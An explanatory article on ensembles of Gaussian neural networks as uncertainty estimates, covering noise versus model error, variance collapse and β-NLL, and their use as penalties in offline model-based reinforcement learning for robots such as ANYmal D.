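# Ensembles of Gaussian models as uncertainty estimates: predicted variance, disagreement and the maximum predicted standard deviation

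## What the estimate is for and the terms it uses

An ensemble of Gaussian models is a group of neural networks that each take the same input and output a predicted mean and a variance around it. Researchers use these ensembles to estimate how wrong a prediction is likely to be at inputs where the right answer is unknown. The method is common in robotics and reinforcement learning, and in principle it works for any problem where a network predicts a quantity. Setting it up is easy, since an engineer only has to train the same network several times and compute the estimate from their outputs, but judging how far to trust the estimate is harder.

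In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a network to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The robot's state, updated fifty times a second, consists of 45 numbers: the velocity and rotation of its body, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each of its twelve joints. The network takes the last 32 states and the commands sent to the joints, and predicts the next state. When its predictions are fed back in as input, the network becomes a simulator in which a controller can practise walking. An engineer can compare a prediction with what the robot did only if someone recorded the movement. For other movements, the engineer needs an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is.

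Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) conclude in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that any estimate of the model's error has to rely on a proxy, because the true behaviour of the system is unknown. Li and colleagues gave their network five separate sets of output layers and used the spread among the five predictions as the proxy.

### Terms

*Regression* means predicting a number from other facts, such as the length of a drive to work from the hour of departure. A *Gaussian prediction* gives a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number, such as a mean of 35 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. If drive times follow this Gaussian distribution, about 68% of drives will take between 30 and 40 minutes, and about 95% between 25 and 45. A *Gaussian network* outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every input. Training it by *maximum likelihood* means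 adjusting its weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under its predictions.

An *ensemble* is several such networks trained independently, and each network is a *member*. *Disagreement* is the spread of the members' predicted means for the same input. An *uncertainty score* is any single number computed from the members' outputs as a proxy for the likely error.

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the predictor lacks knowledge. *Aleatoric uncertainty*, or noise, is the spread of outcomes that would remain even for someone who knew the true process exactly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a coin flip, for which even the best possible model can provide only probabilities. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the true process. Their example is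 whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but can look it up in a dictionary. Many authors also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can reduce, but *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that reducibility depends on what one counts as knowledge.

The distinction between noise and ignorance also depends on the choice of inputs. Rain slows traffic, so its effect is noise to a model that receives only the hour of departure. If the model also receives the weather, it can learn to predict part of that variation. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore treat the split as a modelling convention and warn against reading it as a property of the data.

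*Misfit* is the gap between the predicted mean and the true mean at one input. If drives at eight o'clock average 42 minutes over a year and the network predicts a mean of 35, its misfit is 7 minutes. Misfit is a fact about the model, while epistemic uncertainty is a state of ignorance, and one can occur without the other. For example, a person who correctly guesses that "kichwa" means "head" is still uncertain.

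Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the gap to two sources by comparing three predictors: the best conceivable one, the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and the one that training produced. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will be wrong however much data one collects, because no straight line matches the curve. A flexible network trained on little data is wrong because many curves pass near the same few points and training produced a wrong one, so more data helps.

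*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in the training data and those the model is later used on, as when a model trained on weekday commutes is used to predict a trip on New Year's Eve. Misfit tends to be largest on such inputs, so this is also where people most want a warning. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses two tests of an uncertainty estimate. One is that the predicted uncertainty should rise when the inputs come from a completely different dataset. The other is *calibration*, the agreement between stated uncertainty and the frequency and size of actual errors. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a driver whose estimated arrival times are usually off by 20 minutes is still well calibrated if he says to expect errors of that size.

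### Two meanings of prediction error

To ask how wrong a prediction was is ambiguous. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, wrote an observed value as an underlying function plus noise, which makes the ambiguity easy to see. In slightly different notation,

$$y = f(x) + n(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the true mean at input $x$ and the noise $n(x)$ averages zero with variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x)$. Let $\mu(x)$ be the predicted mean. The distance from the true mean, $|f(x)-\mu(x)|$, is the misfit. The distance from what actually happened, $|y-\mu(x)|$, is the *outcome error*. Averaging the squared outcome error over many observations at the same input gives

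$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\big] = \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x).$$

This holds because $y-\mu$ equals $(f-\mu)+n$, and the cross term $2(f-\mu)n$ in its square averages to zero. The two squared errors therefore differ on average by exactly the noise variance.

In a toy problem used by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the true function is $x^3$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. At $x=2$ the true mean is 8. If a network predicts 9, its misfit is 1 and its typical (root-mean-square) outcome error is $\sqrt{1+9}\approx 3.2$. A perfect network would reduce the outcome error only to 3.0, so removing the misfit would barely change the result of a test against outcomes. If the training points stop well short of $x=6$ and the network predicts 150 there when the true mean is 216, the misfit is 66 and the noise makes almost no difference under either definition.

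Which error matters depends on how the estimate is used. Someone driving to catch a train cares about outcome error, because bad luck with the traffic lights can make them late just as a bad estimate can. An engineer who wants to know where a simulator misrepresents a robot cares about misfit, and will look in the wrong places if the score is high wherever outcomes are noisy.

Recorded data contain only outcomes, so to measure misfit directly, researchers need a problem whose true function they know, such as the cubic above, or a simulator that stands in for the real world. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a simulator to compare several uncertainty scores with the true error of a learned model of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

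### Offline model-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Ordinarily the policy learns by trial and error. In the offline version there is only a fixed dataset of past behaviour and no chance to collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, name autonomous driving and healthcare as fields where trial and error costs too much but large recorded datasets can exist. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The model-based approach then goes like this:

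1. Train a *dynamics model* on the records, so that it predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Start from a recorded state, take the policy's action, compute the model's predicted next state, and repeat for some number of steps. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*.
3. Adjust the policy so that it earns more reward in the rollouts, then return to step 2.

Step 3 causes the problem. A policy's reward inside the model is its true reward plus the model's error, and training increases the sum. Suppose a hundred gaits would work equally well on the real robot, but the model overestimates the reward of some and underestimates that of others at random. The gait with the highest predicted reward is then the one with the largest overestimate. It will look better than it is even if the model's errors average out to zero across all hundred gaits.

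Frauenknecht and colleagues call this *model exploitation*, and write it as

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat{\eta}(\pi) - C.$$

Here $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less, and $\hat{\eta}(\pi)$ is the same total in the model. $C$ is the maximum amount by which $\hat{\eta}(\pi)$ can exceed $\eta(\pi)$.

When the robot can keep collecting data, new experience corrects some of these mistakes. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran each new policy on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, and used the resulting data to train the next version of the model. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. The rollouts also stopped wherever the model was too uncertain, so the result can't be attributed to new data alone. In offline training, no new data arrives to correct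 the model, so any error the policy has learned to exploit remains.

Li and colleagues had this problem with ANYmal D. They used an *uncertainty penalty*, which multiplies the uncertainty score by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward, so that rollouts with higher uncertainty earn less. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy collected high reward in the model, but on the real dynamics the robot often had collisions or failed to walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robot often stood in place or made small, useless movements. A λ of 1.0 worked. The values 0.5 and 2.0 are only a factor of four apart, so reusing a weight with a score on a different scale can easily cause one of these failures.

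### Three demands on an uncertainty score

People use uncertainty scores to rank errors, estimate their size, or put an upper bound on them. A score's success at one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

A score *ranks* well if it is larger wherever the error is larger. Good ranking is enough to decide which tenth of a batch of predictions to discard or send to a human. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when score and error put the inputs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Multiplying every score by a thousand does not change the correlation.

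The commuter who hears "give or take 5 minutes" wants to know the *size* of the likely error. A common check on size is coverage, the share of actual errors that fall within one predicted standard deviation, which should be about 68% for a Gaussian prediction. Good coverage does not imply good ranking. If every prediction were given the same overall average error, that figure might be about right across the whole dataset without showing which predictions to distrust.

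An *upper bound* is the strictest demand, and it is the one that the theory behind the uncertainty penalty makes. Yu and colleagues call a score $u(s,a)$ an admissible error estimator if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$d\big(\hat{T}(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a),$$

where $T$ is the true distribution of the next state, $\hat{T}$ is the model's, and $d$ is a distance between distributions. With such a score and a suitable λ, they prove that a policy's penalised reward in the model never exceeds its reward in the real environment. The distance $d$ compares whole distributions, so a model that reproduces the noise exactly incurs no error for it. The bound therefore concerns misfit and misjudged noise, and outcome error does not enter.

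About a third of errors should exceed a calibrated standard deviation, so it doesn't work as an upper bound. A valid bound can still be useless for ranking inputs. For example, a very large constant exceeds every error but is the same for every input.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) shows, on the model that Li and colleagues released, that the members' disagreement can rank errors well while underestimating their size. Over the first hundred steps of a rollout, disagreement had a Spearman correlation of +0.90 with the errors, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation as computed from the disagreement, against the 68% that calibration requires. The test covers one robot and one dataset, and Singh trained no policy, so it does not show how the shortfall affects results in practice. If a score is too small by the same factor everywhere, the shortfall may have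 no effect, because a larger λ makes up the difference. Yu and colleagues recommend increasing λ when the score underestimates the error. A single λ cannot compensate for a factor that grows along the rollout, as it did in Singh's measurements.

### Origins

Nix and Weigend (1994) described the basic component, a network with a second output that predicts the variance, so that the error bar can change from one input to the next. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several such networks from different random starting weights, recommended five as a default, and averaged the predicted distributions with equal weight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used such an ensemble as a dynamics model, with each member predicting the next state as a Gaussian. The variance of each Gaussian was meant to capture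 the noise, and the disagreement among members was meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. On a simulated running robot, their method performed about as well as Soft Actor Critic, a strong method without a dynamics model, with an eighth of the data.

Yu and colleagues applied the ensemble to the offline setting in 2020. Their penalty was the *maximum predicted standard deviation*, the largest standard deviation that any member outputs at a given state and action. They took the maximum instead of the average to be more conservative. They reported that the estimator was accurate enough to perform well, but acknowledged that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". Their proof assumes a score that bounds the error, and they did not show that the maximum predicted standard deviation does so.

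## Training one Gaussian network, and what its predicted variance learns

To train a Gaussian network by maximum likelihood, the software minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded outcomes. The logarithm turns a product over thousands of records into a sum. For one record with outcome $y$, predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and leaving out a constant, this *negative log-likelihood* is

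$$L = \tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The difference $y-\mu(x)$ is the *residual*. A large variance makes the second term small but raises the first, so the network can't lower the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The training data don't include the noise level at each input, so the network has to learn the variance from the residuals, which contain error in the predicted mean as well as noise.

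### The best variance for a fixed mean

To find the variance that minimises the loss, hold the mean fixed and treat the variance as the only unknown, as *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) does. With $v$ for the variance and $e$ for the residual, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v-e^2}{2v^2}.$$

The slope is negative when $v$ is smaller than $e^2$ and positive when it is larger, so training moves the variance towards the squared residual. Residuals at neighbouring inputs differ, and a smooth variance function cannot match each of them, so it settles near their average square. That average is the expected squared outcome error, which, as before, equals the noise variance plus the squared misfit:

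$$\sigma^2_{\text{best}}(x) = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the predicted mean is off by 1.2. The best variance is $0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69$, so the network should predict a standard deviation of 1.3, which gives an average loss of 0.76. Predicting the noise's true standard deviation of 0.5, which is 2.6 times too small, would raise the loss to 2.69. A standard deviation 2.6 times too large would raise it only to 1.29, so understating the error increases the loss much more than overstating it by the same factor.

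The value 1.3 is exactly right as an estimate of outcome error but far too high as an estimate of noise. The output does not show how much of it comes from noise and how much from error in the predicted mean, because a network with a perfect mean and noise of 1.3 would output the same number.

The name "Max Aleatoric", which some papers give to the maximum predicted standard deviation, can be misleading because "aleatoric" refers to noise. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the simulated robots in most offline reinforcement learning benchmarks are deterministic, meaning the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The noise variance is therefore zero, and all of the model's error is epistemic. The best predicted variance is then the squared misfit, so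 the score can track model error on these benchmarks. On a real robot with noisy sensors, the same score would mix noise and model error.

### Memorised outcomes

The formula assumes that the mean stays fixed while outcomes vary around it, but in ordinary training the same outcomes determine both the mean and the variance. A network with enough weights can fit its mean to every training point, noise included, which leaves residuals close to zero.

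With a residual of zero, only the first term of the loss remains, and it equals $\log\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.5$ the loss is −0.69, at $\sigma=0.01$ it is −4.6, and every further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3 without limit. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, add that the slope grows as the variance shrinks, so the collapse speeds up once it has begun. (*Heteroskedastic* regression is regression in which the predicted noise may differ from input to input.)

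Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives a formula for how far training residuals understate the error. Let $y$ be the outcome in the training data and $y'$ a fresh outcome at the same input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y'-\mu)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\mu).$$

The covariance measures how much the prediction follows the particular outcome in the training data. If noise pushed that outcome up and the predicted mean rose with it, the residual is smaller than it would be on fresh data. For a network that memorises the training data completely, $\mu=y$ and the covariance equals the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared residual is 0 in training but $2\times0.25=0.5$ on fresh outcomes. The typical error on fresh outcomes is therefore about 0.71, while the network predicts a standard deviation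 near zero.

Collapse mostly damages the scale of the predicted variances. On several datasets, Jordahn and colleagues found that networks often predicted variances close to zero but still ranked them correctly, and that multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, corrected their scale. Collapsed variances may therefore still be usable for ranking errors even when they are useless for estimating the size of those errors.

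### Inputs unlike the training data

The training loss has no term for the variance away from the data, because there are no residuals there. In the earlier cubic example, the training points stop short of $x=6$, where the network predicts 150 and the true mean is 216. The predicted standard deviation at $x=6$ could be 0.1, 3 or 500 with the same training loss. Its value depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from its training inputs.

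Chua and colleagues met this problem when planning with their dynamics models, which often had to make predictions for states absent from their training data. The predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports results for a small network on a simple regression problem. Away from the data, the predicted variance collapsed with the usual outputs and stayed roughly constant when the network output the natural parameters described below, but it would have had to rise to give a useful warning.

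Jordahn and colleagues use a comparison with a two-class classifier to explain why smoothness doesn't protect a Gaussian network from overconfidence. If the classifier's output changes smoothly, it has to pass through 50% between the two classes, so its prediction is uncertain there. A Gaussian network predicts its uncertainty with a separate output, which a smooth mean does not constrain.

The predicted variance therefore treats misfit that appears in the training residuals as noise, but it may not reflect error away from the training data. This is a problem for offline policies, which can lead rollouts into states far from the data, where the model may be wrong without predicting a high variance.

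### How the variance can hold back the mean

The mean's own training also depends on the variance. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

When a network trains on plain squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean $\mu$ is $\mu-y$, so the points with the largest errors influence the weights most. The Gaussian loss divides this slope by the predicted variance. If the predicted standard deviation has grown to match the error, the slope is about $1/(\mu-y)$, and the worst-fitted points influence the weights least.

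*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed the consequence on a curve that any modern network should fit easily, $y=0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network found the best fit within 100,000 updates when trained on squared error, but still had not fitted the whole curve after ten million when trained on the Gaussian loss. The failure persisted across optimisers, architectures and settings.

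The network began with roughly the best straight line through the data and a variance wide enough to cover the gaps. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend the mean. Then the network began to fit one end of the curve, and its predicted variance there fell, which gave those points more weight. The added weight improved the fit there, which increased the weight further. Dividing by the variance affects the mean in the same way as drawing the badly fitted points less often. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the equivalent probability of drawing a given point from the badly fitted region fell to about one in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 under even sampling.

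The true mean still minimises the loss, so the fault is in how training proceeds. The predicted variance is then badly misleading as an estimate of noise. A flat line through this sine wave would leave typical residuals of about 0.28, and a variance fitted to them would suggest noise 28 times larger than the real noise. That variance would be correct as a warning about error, but better training would have removed the error.

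Giving less weight to uncertain points can help when the scatter at an input is real noise, because a single outcome there carries little information about the mean. *Halo* (2026) reports that forecasting networks made better point forecasts when they also learned the scale of the noise. But the loss cannot distinguish a noisy region from one that is hard to learn. In a task that involved predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points the Gaussian loss had given little weight were the most important in the dataset, because they recorded the physical interactions that were hard to predict.

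### β-NLL

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues proposed is to multiply each record's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The software treats this factor as a constant when it computes slopes, so the network cannot reduce its loss by manipulating the factor. The slope for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and at $\beta=1$ the mean trains exactly as it would on squared error. The table gives the size of the gradient on the predicted mean for two points whose predicted standard deviation already matches the error.

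| Error at the point | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the recommended starting point, the networks fitted the sine curve without difficulty. On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, the error in the predicted motion was about 41% lower than with the ordinary Gaussian loss, and slightly lower than that of a network trained on squared error alone. The gains were smaller on twelve standard regression datasets. Training on squared error was among the best methods for accuracy on all twelve, β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ on seven, and the ordinary Gaussian loss on five. Methods that replace the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution generally gave the outcomes higher likelihood than β-NLL did, but their means were usually less accurate.

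β-NLL leaves the best variance unchanged at noise plus squared misfit. It can reduce the second part by improving the mean, but whatever misfit remains still goes into the variance.

Later work has given the method a firmer basis and proposed alternatives to it. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) notes that setting $\beta=1$ is equivalent, up to constants, to using a *natural gradient*, which measures a training step by how much it changes the predicted distribution. Shifting the mean by 0.1 changes a narrow Gaussian much more than a wide one, so the natural gradient allows larger steps where the variance is large, which cancels the division by $\sigma^2$.

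Another approach changes what the network outputs. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes the *natural parametrisation*, in which the outputs are $\mu/\sigma^2$ and a negative multiple of $1/\sigma^2$. The slope of the loss with respect to the first output is then the prediction error, not divided by the variance. The paper's results suggest that this change may help only where the noise varies across the training set.

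β-NLL remains in use. *Patch2Loc* (2025), which looks for lesions in brain scans, adopts it with $\beta=0.5$ because of the fault in the ordinary loss, and *CAAL* (2026) uses it as one of three standard methods to beat in atmospheric regression.

Jordahn and colleagues question how common the fault is. They trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of numbers, and the ordinary Gaussian loss gave means about as accurate as those from the alternatives. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the held-out likelihood peaked, which can happen before the mean has finished improving, and then blamed the loss for the poor mean.

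Regier's measurements partly support them. In one training run the held-out likelihood was best after 278 passes through the data, while the mean kept improving until pass 337. But a similar network trained on squared error reached a more accurate mean than the Gaussian network had at any point, so stopping later would not have made the Gaussian network's mean as accurate. Early stopping also cannot explain a sine curve that stayed badly fitted for ten million updates. The fault is real, but it depends on the problem. Comparing the mean with that of a network trained on squared error is an easy way to check for it.

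### Bounds on the log-variance

A variance has to be positive, and a network's raw output can be any number. The usual solution is to let the network output the logarithm of the variance, $\ell$, and take its exponential. A modest change in $\ell$ then becomes a very large change in variance, which makes wild values away from the data more likely. Chua and colleagues added two soft limits:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell_{\max} - \mathrm{softplus}(\ell_{\max}-\ell), \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell_{\min} + \mathrm{softplus}(\ell-\ell_{\min}),$$

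where $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$. For large positive $z$ this function is almost equal to $z$, and for large negative $z$ it is almost zero. An $\ell$ well inside the limits therefore passes through nearly unchanged, and one far outside ends up close to the nearer limit. The limits are themselves learned, and a small penalty pulls them inwards so that they stay near the highest and lowest values found on the training data. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same device in an ensemble, with one pair of limits for each predicted quantity that all members share.

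Chua and colleagues found that the limits helped significantly, which makes sense for planning because one exploding variance can ruin a simulated trajectory. But the upper limit is a drawback for an uncertainty score. If the largest standard deviation on the training data is 4, the network can predict at most about 4 for any input, even one where its mean is off by 66. The score then cannot bound the error at that input, and it levels off where errors are growing.

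The lower limit prevents the predicted variance from collapsing suddenly away from the training data, but it offers less protection against memorisation. When the training residuals shrink towards zero, the lowest predicted variance on the training data shrinks with them, and a learned limit can decrease too.

### Early stopping and regularisation

Early stopping means checking the network on held-out data during training and keeping the version that did best. It is the standard defence against collapse, because the likelihood of held-out outcomes drops sharply when the predicted variance is too small.

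Regier shows the weakness of early stopping on a simulated problem with 10,000 training examples and 200 quantities to predict in each. He divided the squared error on test data by the predicted variance and took the average, which is 1 when the variance has the right size. The mean improved over hundreds of passes through the data, while the ratio moved steadily further from 1. Early stopping takes both the mean and the variance from the same point in training, when the mean could still improve and the variance is already too small. Jordahn and colleagues instead stopped based on the accuracy of the mean, which gives a better mean but a variance whose scale needs correcting afterwards.

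*Regularisation* is any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights. Regier tuned several of these over 100 trials for each problem and also stopped training early, but the ratio for ordinary Gaussian networks was still 1.10 on the problem above and 1.51 on a harder one. A ratio of 1.51 corresponds to errors about 23% larger than the predicted standard deviation. On a third problem, with only 20 quantities to predict, the ratio was 1.01, so a network with plenty of data and few outputs may hardly underestimate its errors. Regier also tried β-NLL, which changed little because the network still estimates the mean and the variance from the same records.

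Sharing layers between the mean and variance outputs can act as regularisation too. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compares networks that predict how much a radio signal weakens between two points. Over 60 training runs per design, networks with shared layers had an average held-out loss of 3.37, against 3.46 for separate networks. The separate networks' results also varied about ten times as much from run to run.

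### Training the mean first

If collapse comes from estimating the variance on residuals that fitting the mean has already shrunk, the direct fix is to estimate it on other residuals. In 1994, Nix and Weigend trained the mean, froze it, fit the variance on held-out data, and then trained both together. Jordahn and colleagues skip the joint training and instead train an ordinary network for the mean, then fit a linear function for the variance on held-out records.

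A network trained only for the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. Suppose one input determines the mean and another determines the noise. The second input does not improve the mean, so the network's later layers may lose it. Jordahn and colleagues therefore take the variance from intermediate layers as well as the last one. Their results are consistent with this explanation. On one molecular energy, their method reached a test loss of −3.46 (lower is better), against −2.93 for ordinary Gaussian training. A method called Faithful, which trains the shared layers only for the mean and reads the variance from the last of them, reached −2.32. The competing methods had already had their scale corrected on the same held-out data. However, β-NLL did better than the new method on a dataset of Californian house prices.

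The held-out set can be small. On another molecular energy, the method of Jordahn and colleagues needed only 200 held-out records, about 0.2% of the training set, to beat networks that learned the mean and variance together. Where data are scarcer, *cross-fitting* lets every record help train both the mean and the variance. Regier splits the data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each leaving out a different part. Each record's residual comes from the network that was not trained on it, and a separate network learns the variance from these residuals.

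On a problem of reconstructing distant galaxies from distorted images, this lowered the ratio of squared error to predicted variance from 1.20 to 1.03 and cut the squared error of the predicted mean by more than half. Training took about an hour instead of less than ten minutes. To check that the held-out residuals were responsible, Regier repeated the procedure on one of the simulated problems with residuals from the networks' own training data, and the ratio there rose from 0.99 to about 1.15.

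A variance learned this way is still noise plus squared misfit, and it approaches the noise only as the mean approaches the truth. It is more useful, though, because the misfit is now the misfit on new records, which is what someone relying on the prediction will face. But those records come from the same dataset as the rest, so the predicted variance is still extrapolation wherever a policy leaves that dataset.

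## Building the ensemble and splitting its variance

Away from its training data, a single Gaussian network predicts a variance that no residual has constrained, and an engineer has nothing to compare it with. Training several networks on the same problem provides a comparison. Their means should lie close together where the data settle the answer, and can drift apart where the data leave it open. The procedure is short:

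1. Choose one network design and one loss, usually the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Feed each member the records in its own random order. Optionally, give each its own random sample of the records as well.
4. Train the members separately, which can happen in parallel because they exchange nothing.
5. Optionally, discard the members with the highest error on held-out records.
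6. Combine the remaining predictions with equal weight.

### Why the members differ

The networks vary mainly because they start from different weights. Many settings of a neural network's weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues, who found that networks with different random seeds end up in separate regions of low loss, with high-loss settings between them. Two such networks can make matching predictions on the training inputs but different ones elsewhere. Simpler models may not vary in this way. For example, ordinary linear regression typically has a single best solution, so ten linear models fully trained on the same records would be identical wherever they started.

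Data order matters because training updates the weights after each small batch of records, so a different order produces a different sequence of updates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and random shuffling together were enough for good results. They did not test the two separately, so their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

The optional third source is the *bootstrap*. For each member, the software draws $N$ times at random from a dataset of $N$ records, putting each record back after drawing it. Some records appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given record never appears is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is about 37% for large $N$, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct records. In an ensemble of five, all the members train on only about a tenth of the records. Bootstrapping makes the disagreement reflect how much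 the prediction depends on the particular records collected. A noisy outcome that pulls the mean upwards does so only in the members that trained on it, whereas without bootstrapping it can pull every member in the same direction.

The two papers behind the method differ on whether to bootstrap the training data. Chua and colleagues did so for their dynamics models, because bootstrapped ensembles give reasonable uncertainty estimates with no extra settings to tune. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on all the data and reported that bootstrapping made performance worse. They argue that bootstrapping suits models with no randomness of their own, whereas neural networks already vary and lose accuracy when trained on fewer distinct records. Their finding is about the overall quality of the predictions, so bootstrapping might still make disagreement between members a better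 warning of error.

Training five separate networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so some designs reduce the computation by letting the members share weights. The ANYmal D network, for example, has five sets of output layers on top of shared earlier layers. If the shared layers discard some relevant information, none of the five sets can recover it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that sharing limits how differently members can behave. In one design they review, BatchEnsemble, each member is a small modification of a common set of weights, and later work found that the members make nearly identical predictions.

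### How many members, and which to keep

Both founding papers use ensembles of five members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding members on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. One network misclassified 22.2% of the images, five together misclassified 19.1%, and ten misclassified 18.7%.

A simple model of regression explains why the gains shrink. Suppose that repeated training runs produce means scattered independently, with variance $v$, around a centre that is itself off by $b$. The expected squared error of the average of $M$ members is then

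$$b^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

Averaging five members removes 80% of the scatter, and averaging ten removes 90%. Adding members does not reduce $b$, the error shared by the training runs.

Five members are a small sample for estimating how much the members' means scatter, though. If the means follow a Gaussian distribution, a variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. With ten members the standard error falls to 47%, and reaching 20% takes about fifty. An ensemble large enough to give a good average prediction can therefore still give only a rough estimate of disagreement at any single input.

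A common recipe in offline reinforcement learning trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out records. This guards against failed training runs, which can be frequent. Krogh and Vedelsby trained ensembles of five small networks on a square wave in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). When every network trained on all 200 examples, in about half the runs none of the five converged. This seldom happened when each network held out some examples for testing. Their analysis of how to weight members also supports dropping some, since a member's best weight can be exactly zero if it predicts badly or is too similar to the others. The seven-to-five recipe checks only for bad predictions on held-out records, not for similarity, and it cannot identify networks that fit the data well but extrapolate badly.

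### The variance of an equal mixture

Suppose three members predict means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 at one input, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Combining their Gaussians with equal weight gives a *mixture*. Sampling from the mixture means picking one member at random and then drawing from that member's Gaussian. The mixture's mean is the average of the $M$ predicted means, $\bar\mu = \frac1M\sum_m \mu_m$, which is 1.4 here.

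To find the variance, start from the average of $y^2$. For a single Gaussian this is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$, and for the mixture it is the average of that quantity over the members. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \frac1M\sum_m\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big) - \bar\mu^2 = \frac1M\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The second step holds because the variance of the means is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The total variance is therefore the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means, which is a case of the *law of total variance*.

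| Member | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance from 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Average | 1.4 | | 0.167 | 0.187 |

The two averages add up to 0.353 before rounding, so the total ensemble standard deviation is 0.59. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from disagreement.

A failed training run can also inflate the variance of the means. In this example, a fourth member that predicts a mean of 6.0 would raise it from 0.187 to 4.11, with nearly all of the increase due to that one bad network.

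The formula divides by $M$, as NumPy does by default, but PyTorch divides by $M-1$ by default. With five members, dividing by $M-1$ makes the standard deviation of the means 12% larger, enough to matter when someone reuses a penalty weight from another project.

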